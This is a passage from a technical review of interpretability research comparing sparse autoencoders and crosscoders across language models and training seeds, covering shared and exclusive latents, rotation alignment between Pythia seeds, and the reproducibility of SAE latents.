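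No one knows which concepts are truly exclusive to one of these models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a direct map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's decoder direction. They then steered both models by adding the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's while each generated text. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 marks the least similar effects. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder did.

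A few reserved latents corresponded to clear differences in behaviour. One in Qwen controlled how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering either latent strongly affected its own model but had almost no effect on the other. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, a latent in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not expected this difference.

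The five dedicated crosscoders trained for the Llama comparison varied in seed and in the size of the reserved sets. The main Qwen latent appeared in all five, the Llama latent in four, and narrower latents about Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending in only two or three.

Most reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference between the models. In a random sample of latents with the maximum exclusivity score, Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years and the Django web framework. Both models surely represent all of these concepts. Both reserved sets also contained latents for hacking, sexual content, violence and medical misinformation, and the two models refused requests on these topics in similar ways.

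The size of the reserved sets may explain part of this. The experimenters chose 5%, or about 6,550 latents per model, without knowing how many exclusive concepts existed. If there are fewer than that, the spare reserved latents can still reduce the error by representing shared concepts. The 90% left for shared latents also follows from this choice, so it doesn't measure how similar the models are.

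A high exclusivity score can also result from packing, because a single map has to translate every direction at once and may fail for some concepts that both models have but arrange differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. They think Llama may well have the concept behind Qwen's political latent without having a direction that corresponds linearly to that latent.

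### Does joint training discover shared concepts or impose them?

For a fixed code, the best $D_B$ is the linear map that predicts host B's activations from that code with the least error. A latent can therefore have a long direction in B whenever B's activations correlate with it. Suppose host A represents dogs, host B represents grass, and most dogs in the photographs stand on grass. A single latent could contribute "dog" to A and "grass" to B while using only one place in the code. The latent would look shared even though the two concepts are different.

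Some evidence suggests that this kind of imposition occurs. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders trained on many layers of a single transformer. Their decoder lengths were spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a latent was active. The same could happen across different networks, but the experiment did not test this. In the vision experiment, Thasarathan and colleagues generated images that activated the same latent as strongly as possible in each model. For simpler concepts, the patterns in DinoV2's images were much larger than those in the other models' images. For a latent that responded to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds.

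Other evidence suggests that at least some of the sharing is real. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour in Llama, which they had found without a crosscoder. For each one, they picked the ten shared latents with the most similar Llama directions and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced similar behaviour, which would be less likely if the two models' activations were only correlated. The separate vision SAEs are also evidence of real sharing, since their training did not reward finding shared concepts, yet the latents with the most agreement matched them best.

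The most useful control would be to repeat the joint training with one network replaced by a copy with random weights. The inputs, dictionary size and incentive to share latents would stay the same, but the copy would have learned no concepts. If nearly as many latents still looked shared, joint training itself would be producing most of the apparent sharing. If the number fell sharply, most of the original sharing would depend on what the networks had learned. Some simple latents would probably still look shared, because even a random network's activations carry information about colours or individual tokens, so the comparison should count simple and complex latents separately.

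This control gives an overall rate but doesn't identify which latents are genuine. To identify them, researchers could train several ordinary SAEs on each host and search both sets for each joint latent, matching latents by the inputs that activate them. A shared concept should appear in both hosts about as often as an ordinary latent reappears when its SAE is retrained.

Latents that pass this test could also be used to compare packing. Joint training already pairs their directions, so one could calculate the relational similarity of $D_A$ and $D_B$ without a separate matching step. Neither Thasarathan and colleagues nor Jiralerspong and Bricken make this comparison, so their results mainly concern the code and do not show how similarly the networks arrange the concepts they share.

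## Identical transformers trained from different random seeds

If two networks share both their concepts and the angles between them, their dictionaries differ only by a rotation. An SAE trained on one network would fail on the other until the other network's activations were rotated to match. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reports this pattern in transformers that differ only in their random seed. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and some of its measurements conflict with its explanation.

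### Fitting one rotation between two hosts

McCann studied a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, two layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It reads strings of brackets and outputs the current bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the string is valid so far. He trained five copies that shared input and output weights, and five more that shared no weights. He also used nine public versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. He trained ReLU SAEs on these models, mostly with eight latents per dimension, which gives 4,096 latents for Pythia. He then applied the SAE from one seed to the activations of the others.

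To correct for a difference in axes, he used a standard method called orthogonal Procrustes. It takes the activations of both hosts on the same text, subtracts each host's mean, and puts them in two tables, $X_A$ and $X_B$, with one row per token. It then looks for the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the second table closest to the first:

$$\|X_B R - X_A\|_F^2 = \|X_B\|_F^2 + \|X_A\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(R^{\top} X_B^{\top} X_A)$$

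Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition $X_B^{\top}X_A = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ turns the trace into $\sum_i \sigma_i q_{ii}$, where $Q = V^{\top}R^{\top}U$ is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $Q = I$, which gives $R = UV^{\top}$.

The table shows the explained variance before and after this correction, and how far $R$ is from the identity matrix, which would leave the activations unchanged.

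| Hosts compared | Unrotated | Rotated | Distance of $R$ from identity | Expected for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Toy, no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.0 |
| Pythia-70m, early and final checkpoints of one seed | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.0 |

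In Pythia, the unrotated scores were negative from the third of the six layers onward. A negative score is what one would expect when an SAE reads the wrong axes. If its output has the right mean but is uncorrelated with the activations, their variances add up in the error, and the explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

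An SAE that produces as much variation as the real activations, but in unrelated directions, scores −1. A difference in means lowers the score further. McCann fitted the rotations on centred activations but doesn't say whether he also corrected the mean in the unrotated test. If he didn't, part of the improvement could come from correcting the mean rather than from the rotation.

### How far a random rotation is from the identity

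The expected distance follows from expanding the square:

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\big((R-I)^{\top}(R-I)\big) = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(R)$$

Each entry of a random rotation has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the trace, a sum of $d$ entries, has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The distance is therefore close to $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 512$ this is 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. McCann's average of 31.99 fits well, and 80% of his values were between 31.94 and 32.03.

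Many rotations that are far from random also have a trace near zero. For example, swapping axis 1 with axis 2, axis 3 with axis 4, and so on gives a distance of exactly 32. McCann recognised this problem and showed that $R$ was not close to any reordering of the axes. He also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 1.000. But that test assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to spread out evenly, which makes a p-value near 1 easy to get. A cyclic shift of the axes has evenly spaced eigenvalues and would also pass.

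A random-looking $R$ is unsurprising, since the transformers start from random weights with no preferred direction. It also isn't evidence that they share concepts, because Procrustes returns an orthogonal matrix for any two tables, and that matrix would probably look just as random for two unrelated transformers.

The comparison between checkpoints shows that an SAE can fail after a much smaller change. A distance of 16.81 means a trace of about 371, or an average cosine of 0.72 between each axis and its rotated version. The axes had changed only partly since the early checkpoint, yet the unrotated score was −0.86. Nearly all of the volume of possible rotations is very close to a distance of 32, so a distance of 16.81 does not cover about half of it, as McCann says. He stresses that the checkpoint result comes from one layer of one seed.

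### Why a stretch changes the best dictionary and a rotation does not

Suppose transformer B's activations are a rotated copy of transformer A's, $x_B = Rx_A$. Any SAE for A then has an equivalent for B, with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$ and decoder $RW_{\text{dec}}$. The new encoder undoes the rotation, so the code is the same for every input. The reconstruction error $e$ becomes $Re$, which has the same length. The sparsity and reconstruction terms of the loss are therefore unchanged, so rotating the best SAE for A gives the best SAE for B.

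This is not true of a map $M$ that stretches some directions more than others. Under $x_B = Mx_A$, one can still keep the code by using the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}M^{-1}$ and the decoder $MW_{\text{dec}}$, but the same error now costs

$$\|Me\|^2 = e^{\top}M^{\top}M e$$

Errors along the directions that $M$ stretches add more to the reconstruction loss. An SAE that can't represent every concept may therefore represent a different set of them, even though $M$ is invertible and no information is lost.

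Take two concepts that are equally common and never present together. In host A, the first produces the activation (1, 0) and the second produces (0, 0.8). Host B doubles the second axis, so the second concept produces (0, 1.6). An SAE with room for only one latent, and with no sparsity penalty or bias terms, has these squared errors on the concept it leaves out:

| Concept represented | Error in host A | Error in host B |
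|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Second | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best SAE for A learns the first concept and reproduces 61% of the total squared length (1 out of 1.64). The best SAE for B learns the second concept and reproduces 72% (2.56 out of 3.56). The SAEs differ in both concept and fit, even though halving one number turns B's activations back into A's.

The sparsity penalty can have a similar effect even when there is room for both concepts. With decoder directions of length 1, activating a latent lowers the loss only if its concept's strength exceeds $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1.8$, this threshold is 0.9, so the second concept is strong enough to activate a latent in B, where its strength is 1.6, but not in A, where it is 0.8.

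*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured how much invertible maps can change angles in trained image classifiers while leaving the predictions the same. The cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average in a small digit classifier and by 0.05 in a convolutional network. In both networks, an input kept roughly 8 of its 10 nearest neighbours.

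A transformer's residual stream has less freedom than this. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that each layer of the models they studied first rescales the activation by its length. Doubling the second axis leaves (1, 0) at length 1 but lengthens (0.6, 0.8) from 1 to about 1.71. The layer then divides the two activations by different amounts, and no single matrix can undo that. Only a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale leaves the computation intact, except that some forms of normalisation also ignore a shift along one direction.

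This argument means that the angles inside one trained transformer are not arbitrary, but a second transformer could still have different angles. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this. In a small vision transformer without the usual normalisation, they found that a rotation worked at least as well, relative to the best linear map, as it did with normalisation. They suspect that the activations of different networks differ by roughly a rotation because the networks learn the same relations among concepts from the same world, but they have not tested this.

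### Decoder cosines that are too high for a random rotation

McCann also matched the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds, without rotating them. At least 99% of latents in the intermediate layers had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. He concludes that the decoders are similar across host models, while the encoders read from rotated axes.

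A random rotation would not allow this. The decoder has to produce vectors in its own host's activation space, so its directions must rotate along with the activations. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated version is typically only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, in size. Choosing the best of 4,096 unrelated directions raises it only to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{512}} \approx 0.18$$

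One explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random decoder directions and moved little during training. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on about 65,500 tokens (256 sequences of 256 tokens). Lan and colleagues used about 1,500 times as many for the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70m. If two copies of the same starting direction drift independently, and each keeps a cosine of about 0.96 with that direction, their cosine with each other will be 0.92.

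The paper doesn't say how McCann initialised the SAEs, so this remains unconfirmed. But it would explain why SAEs trained on different hosts match better than SAEs retrained on a single host usually do. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared only 30% of their latents in that easier setting. The shared input and output weights in one group of toy networks can't explain the Pythia result, because the Pythia seeds share no weights.

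If the SAEs' shared starting point explains the cosines, retraining the SAEs from different starting points should lower them to about 0.18. Rotating one SAE's decoder by $R$ before matching would test the paper's main claim more directly. If the hosts share concepts and the angles between them, the cosines should be near chance before the rotation and high after it. McCann reports only the unrotated cosines.

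McCann also calls decoder cosine the standard measure in earlier work on whether SAEs find the same features, and says the cross-model literature relies almost entirely on it. His post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, names Lan and colleagues among those who reported high decoder cosines as evidence of universality. His warning about raw cosines is sound, but he is wrong about Lan and colleagues. They had already avoided the problem by using SVCCA and RSA, which rotation doesn't affect.

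### Good reconstruction without shared concepts

The recovery in explained variance also needs a baseline. In the toy networks, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors contain no information about brackets or nesting depths, yet the SAE explained 94% to 98% of their variance, compared with 97.6% to 99.0% for another seed's rotated activations in the group with shared weights. A high score may therefore show only that the rotation aligned the two networks' directions of high and low variance.

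An SAE with many active latents can reconstruct vectors it has never seen. Suppose its 4,096 decoder directions are random and untrained, and its encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction, applies a ReLU and rescales the result. About half the latents are active on any input. Their contributions along the input add up, while those in other directions mostly cancel. For $n$ latents and $d$-dimensional activations, the squared error is about $2d/n$ of the input's squared length, which is 0.25 when $d = 512$ and $n = 4096$. Shrinking the output slightly lowers the error to about 0.20, so this SAE would reproduce about 80% of the squared length of any activation from any host.

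McCann's SAEs had a sparsity penalty, but he doesn't report $L_0$, so it is hard to know how far they were from this extreme. Their scores were negative in later layers, so they did not reconstruct everything. But at one early Pythia site, the average unrotated score was 0.75, even though the hosts share no weights. That SAE could apparently reconstruct activations along directions that its own host didn't favour.

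A better baseline would be a rotation fitted without using the pairing between tokens. One could rank each host's directions of variation from largest to smallest and rotate each direction onto the one with the same rank in the other host. This would match the covariances as closely as a rotation can, but it would contain no information about which tokens activate which concepts. If it restored explained variance as well as Procrustes does, the recovery under Procrustes would not be evidence of shared concepts.

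McCann's test of the codes is more informative. He ran the same SAE on two hosts' activations for the same text and correlated each latent's activity on one host with its activity on the other. In Pythia, the average correlation at each site ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, compared with at most 8% before. In the toy model, the averages after rotation ranged from 0.27 to 0.74.

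The rotation therefore recovers some shared concepts, because matching the covariance alone would give no reason for a latent to be active on the same tokens in both models. The remaining difference isn't small, although McCann calls it a small residual. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variance in a latent's activity. Explained variance was close to its ceiling at several of the same sites, so reconstruction recovered much better than the codes did.

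The transformers may share more concepts than McCann's correlations suggest. Wang and colleagues found best-match correlations averaging 0.725 between two seeds of Pythia-160m. McCann's test instead uses the same rotation for every latent and keeps the original encoder, so a small error in a latent's direction could make it respond to the wrong tokens. The two figures come from different models and SAEs, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

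The toy networks also differ in ways that a rotation cannot remove. McCann aligned their weights as closely as he could, using a rotation and reordering the attention heads and neurons. He then measured how much removing each of ten components raised one seed's loss, and used those effects to predict the effects in another seed. The correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks produced nearly the same outputs. This doesn't fit well with his statement that such networks compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, unless he meant only the activations and not the steps that produce them.

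### Moving steering vectors between hosts

If rotating a concept's direction in one model gives the direction for the same concept in another, steering the second model with the rotated vector should have the same effect as steering the first with the original. McCann built his steering vectors by subtracting the average activation for one class of inputs from the average for another, then added them unchanged to the activations of models trained from other seeds.

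In the toy networks with shared output weights, how well vectors worked in other seeds varied. One that shifted the reported nesting depth worked almost equally well in other seeds. One that made the network overlook invalid strings needed about four times the dose in other seeds. A third, related to closing brackets, reduced accuracy in other seeds by 18 percentage points at a dose that had no effect in the seed it came from.

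McCann then tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in Pythia. They had 1.8 to 10 times as much effect in other seeds as in their own, which he calls "inverted" transfer. But he measured the effect as a KL divergence, which measures only the size of the change in the output distribution, so a larger value doesn't show that the vectors had the opposite effect. A random rotation wouldn't produce an inversion either, since it leaves a vector nearly at right angles to its counterpart. He doesn't report the effect of random vectors of the same length, which would be the natural comparison.

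The abstract says that a single rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the paper reports no experiment with rotated steering vectors. In his post, McCann predicts that steering will work better after rotation, and he lists this among the predictions that could prove him wrong if they fail.

Murphy and Brostow tested that prediction in a different setting. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They used 17 models from five families, including Pythia, Llama and Gemma. For each of 56 pairs of source and receiving models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and steered the receiving model with the rotated directions of 300 other words. They then compared the resulting changes in the probabilities of 2,499 other words with the changes produced by the receiving model's own direction.

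| Map between models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaled axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

These are rank correlations, and rotations fitted on mismatched words scored about zero. The rotation recovers about 92% of what the best linear map achieves, and rescaling each model's axes by its own covariance closes almost all of the remaining gap. So the models appear to differ by a rotation and a modest stretch. By the earlier argument, even a modest stretch could lead an SAE to choose different concepts when its dictionary is too small to hold them all.

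A weak transfer can look strong when compared with the best linear map. When Murphy and Brostow rotated word directions from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotation had 84% of the best linear map's effect but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Their language-model experiment used directions for single words, which are closely tied to a model's output, so the result may not extend to every SAE latent.

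*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps instead of rotations to transfer SAE weights and steering vectors between language models of different sizes. Starting a larger model's SAE from the transferred weights could halve the compute needed to train it. Transferred steering vectors and probes (simple classifiers that read a property from the activations) also worked well. However, latents for meaning and latents for text structure transferred noticeably differently, which an average over the whole dictionary would hide.

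McCann argues that his result makes theirs more precise, because the best map between seeds is a rotation and not just any affine map. His experiments don't establish this, since he fitted only rotations. Every rotation is an affine map, so the best affine map would fit the same activations at least as well as the best rotation, and he doesn't report how much better it would fit.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) tests whether codes transfer better than activations. It maps SAE codes from Gemma 2 2B to the activation space of Gemma 2 9B and uses the result for steering. This worked better than mapping the smaller model's activations directly, as expected if the two models share a code but have different dictionaries. However, the advantage may not come entirely from shared concepts, because a code has many more entries than an activation and so gives the map more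 parameters to fit.

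## Autoencoders retrained on the same activations

When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, retraining the SAEs lowered the similarity scores more than changing the host did. To isolate the effect of retraining, researchers keep the host, its activations and the SAE's design fixed, and change only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. Both SAEs then share axes, so raw cosines are meaningful.

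### Matching latents one to one

For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

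$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents so that the total cosine similarity across all pairs is as high as possible. Suppose latent 1 has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with candidates A and B, and latent 2 has 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Pairing latent 1 with A, its closest candidate, leaves latent 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A, for a total of 1.6.

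Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from larger SAEs, with about 131,000 latents.

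They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other SAEs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have had no match. So some latents must be much more reproducible than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

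An unmatched latent can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could predict where the latent was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the latent's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, unmatched latents had lower scores than matched ones.

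These comparisons require autoencoders trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues used that collection when they found that most features persist from layer to layer, so the shared seed may explain part of their result. A shared seed may also explain part of McCann's surprisingly high decoder cosines.

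### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reproducible each latent was. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if this rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

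About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. The average rate was about 75%, compared with 42% in Pythia-160M, but the two studies used different models, types of activation, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

To measure how much stable and unstable latents contribute to the reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each. Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance, even though it eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations, while removing the stable latents lowered it much more. The result was similar when they put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

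Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while descriptions of stable latents more often mention phrases, such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone.

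Reproducibility also depends on whether the host network has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received high-scoring descriptions. A latent's reappearance in a second SAE is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a plausible description is.

### Dictionary size, sparsity, training and SAE design

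Both groups found that two SAEs agree less when more latents are active at once and more after longer training. But in GPT-2, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training, and that share was barely falling.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

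Synthetic experiments suggest why a larger dictionary could either raise or lower agreement between runs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) scores two dictionaries by their average absolute cosine similarity after Hungarian matching. An SAE with 160 latents for 80 true features recovered those features with a score of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because the spare latents duplicated different features in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because the SAE had too few latents to cover every feature, and different runs represented different ones. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so researchers can't tell in advance which problem they will face.

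The SAE's design also matters. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents throughout.

| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

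ReLU is the most reproducible design here, but it explains less of the variance than TopK does with about the same number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK.

Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.80, among the highest of the designs they tried, and ReLU scored lower. They chose each design's settings to give the most consistent result. Their ReLU SAE had many latents that were hardly ever active, and these matched poorly and lowered the average. Rare latents also matched less well in their TopK SAEs, where the average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. A ranking of designs may therefore depend on how many rare latents each has and whether the score includes them.

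### How two runs can divide the same plane differently

Suppose that some of a host's activations lie in a plane, and that an SAE uses three latents to represent them, with at most two active at once. In run A the decoder directions point at 0°, 120° and 240°. In run B they point at 60°, 180° and 300°. Here are the codes for three activations of length 1:

| Activation | Code in run A | Code in run B |
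|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 30° | (1.15, 0.58, 0) | (1.15, 0, 0.58) |
| 60° | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Both runs perfectly reconstruct every point in the same plane. But the closest directions across the two runs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents counts as shared.

The distribution of activations determines whether the choice between A and B is arbitrary. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, neither run is better. If they occur only at 0°, 120° and 240°, run A needs one active latent with value 1, while run B needs two whose values sum to 2. A penalty on the size of the code, as in ReLU SAEs, then favours run A. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents fits these activations equally well with either dictionary, which is consistent with the finding that TopK dictionaries become less reproducible as $k$ increases.

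Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the evidence for a shared subspace is weaker than the phrase "low-dimensional" suggests. The researchers estimated that the decoder directions of unstable latents effectively fill 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A subspace that large contains roughly 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so a high overlap between runs should be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

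A more convincing test used a simple classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on another, so unstable latents tend to lie in a recognisable part of the activation space even though their individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Matching one latent to several

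Letting several latents choose the same partner, instead of requiring one-to-one matches, makes almost no difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction under both rules, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the rules agreed on nearly all matches, with an overlap of 0.978.

A sparse map goes further by writing one latent's direction as a weighted sum of a few directions from the other SAE. In matrix form,

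$$D_A \approx D_B M$$

where each column of $M$ has only a few nonzero entries. In the plane example, run A's direction at 0° is exactly the sum of run B's directions at 60° and 300°. The map recovers completely what one-to-one matching scores at 0.5.

Using more directions should improve the fit even when the dictionaries are unrelated, so this comparison also needs a baseline. In 768 dimensions, the ten closest of 16,384 random directions could together account for roughly 15% of the squared length of an unrelated direction. A sparse map recovers more shared structure than one-to-one matching only if it improves the fit by more than it would for unrelated dictionaries.

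Even when the directions in two SAEs can be mapped accurately onto each other, the SAEs can differ in which of those directions are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, used sparse maps to transfer attribution graphs between SAEs trained from different seeds. An attribution graph estimates how changing one latent would affect the latents at the next layer. The transferred graphs lost much of their content when each SAE kept only the latents that its own TopK rule had selected, and the lost content belonged to latents just below the cutoff.

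A small change can easily move a latent across the TopK cutoff. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, Li found that setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations attract attention to those tokens. They can also concentrate most of a layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component.

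Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that TopK SAEs rebuild this direction from different latents in each run. They trained SAEs on ten models and measured each latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that latent to zero. They checked whether the 50 most important latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, only 5.5% did, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

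Their proof that the reconstruction isn't unique uses a small construction. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ a direction at a right angle to it, both of length 1. Two latents with directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

can reconstruct an activation $av$, with $a$ positive, if each takes the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their components along $u$ cancel. Another run can use a different direction $u'$ at a right angle to both, and the cosine between the two runs' latents is then $\cos^2\theta$. At $\theta = 60°$ this is 0.25, far below the threshold for a match.

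The cancellation also makes these latents look important. At 60°, removing one of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. When only one is removed, three quarters of the error lies along $u$, a direction absent from the activation. In four real models, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

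Each SAE had only 38 to 106 latents of this kind, about 1% of those in use. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding the latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, without changing the SAE, worked about as well.

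Penalizing the size of the code also increased sharing. In the construction, two latents at 60° to $v$ need a total value of $2a$, while one latent along $v$ needs only $a$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

The correction mostly affects the top of the ranking. Retrained SAEs still shared only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary after the correction, so massive activations are not the main reason they disagree. The ranking also depends on how one removes a latent. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's active values with other values from the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents were shared even before the correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's were.

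Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more, which seems to contradict the result for the top 50. But they removed random sets of latents, in which a few dozen unusual ones would have little influence. Their SAEs also explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, while those of Delisle and Tan explained over 99%, which suggests that the dominant component had less weight in the data Gerasimov and colleagues used.

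That component can also hide poor reconstruction. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Two models with different values of $w_1$ can therefore have very different explained-variance scores even if their SAEs reconstruct the rest of the activations equally well.

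Crosscoders have the same weakness. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, and only 3% to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred when they changed the seed. Removing the dominant component from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93%.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if every SAE that fits the activations well enough must learn the same one, apart from the order and scale of its latents. Song and colleagues start from an identifiability result in sparse coding theory, which requires exact reconstruction with at most $k$ active latents, enough varied data, and a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition if any $2k$ of its decoder directions are linearly independent or, equivalently, if two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same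 activation.

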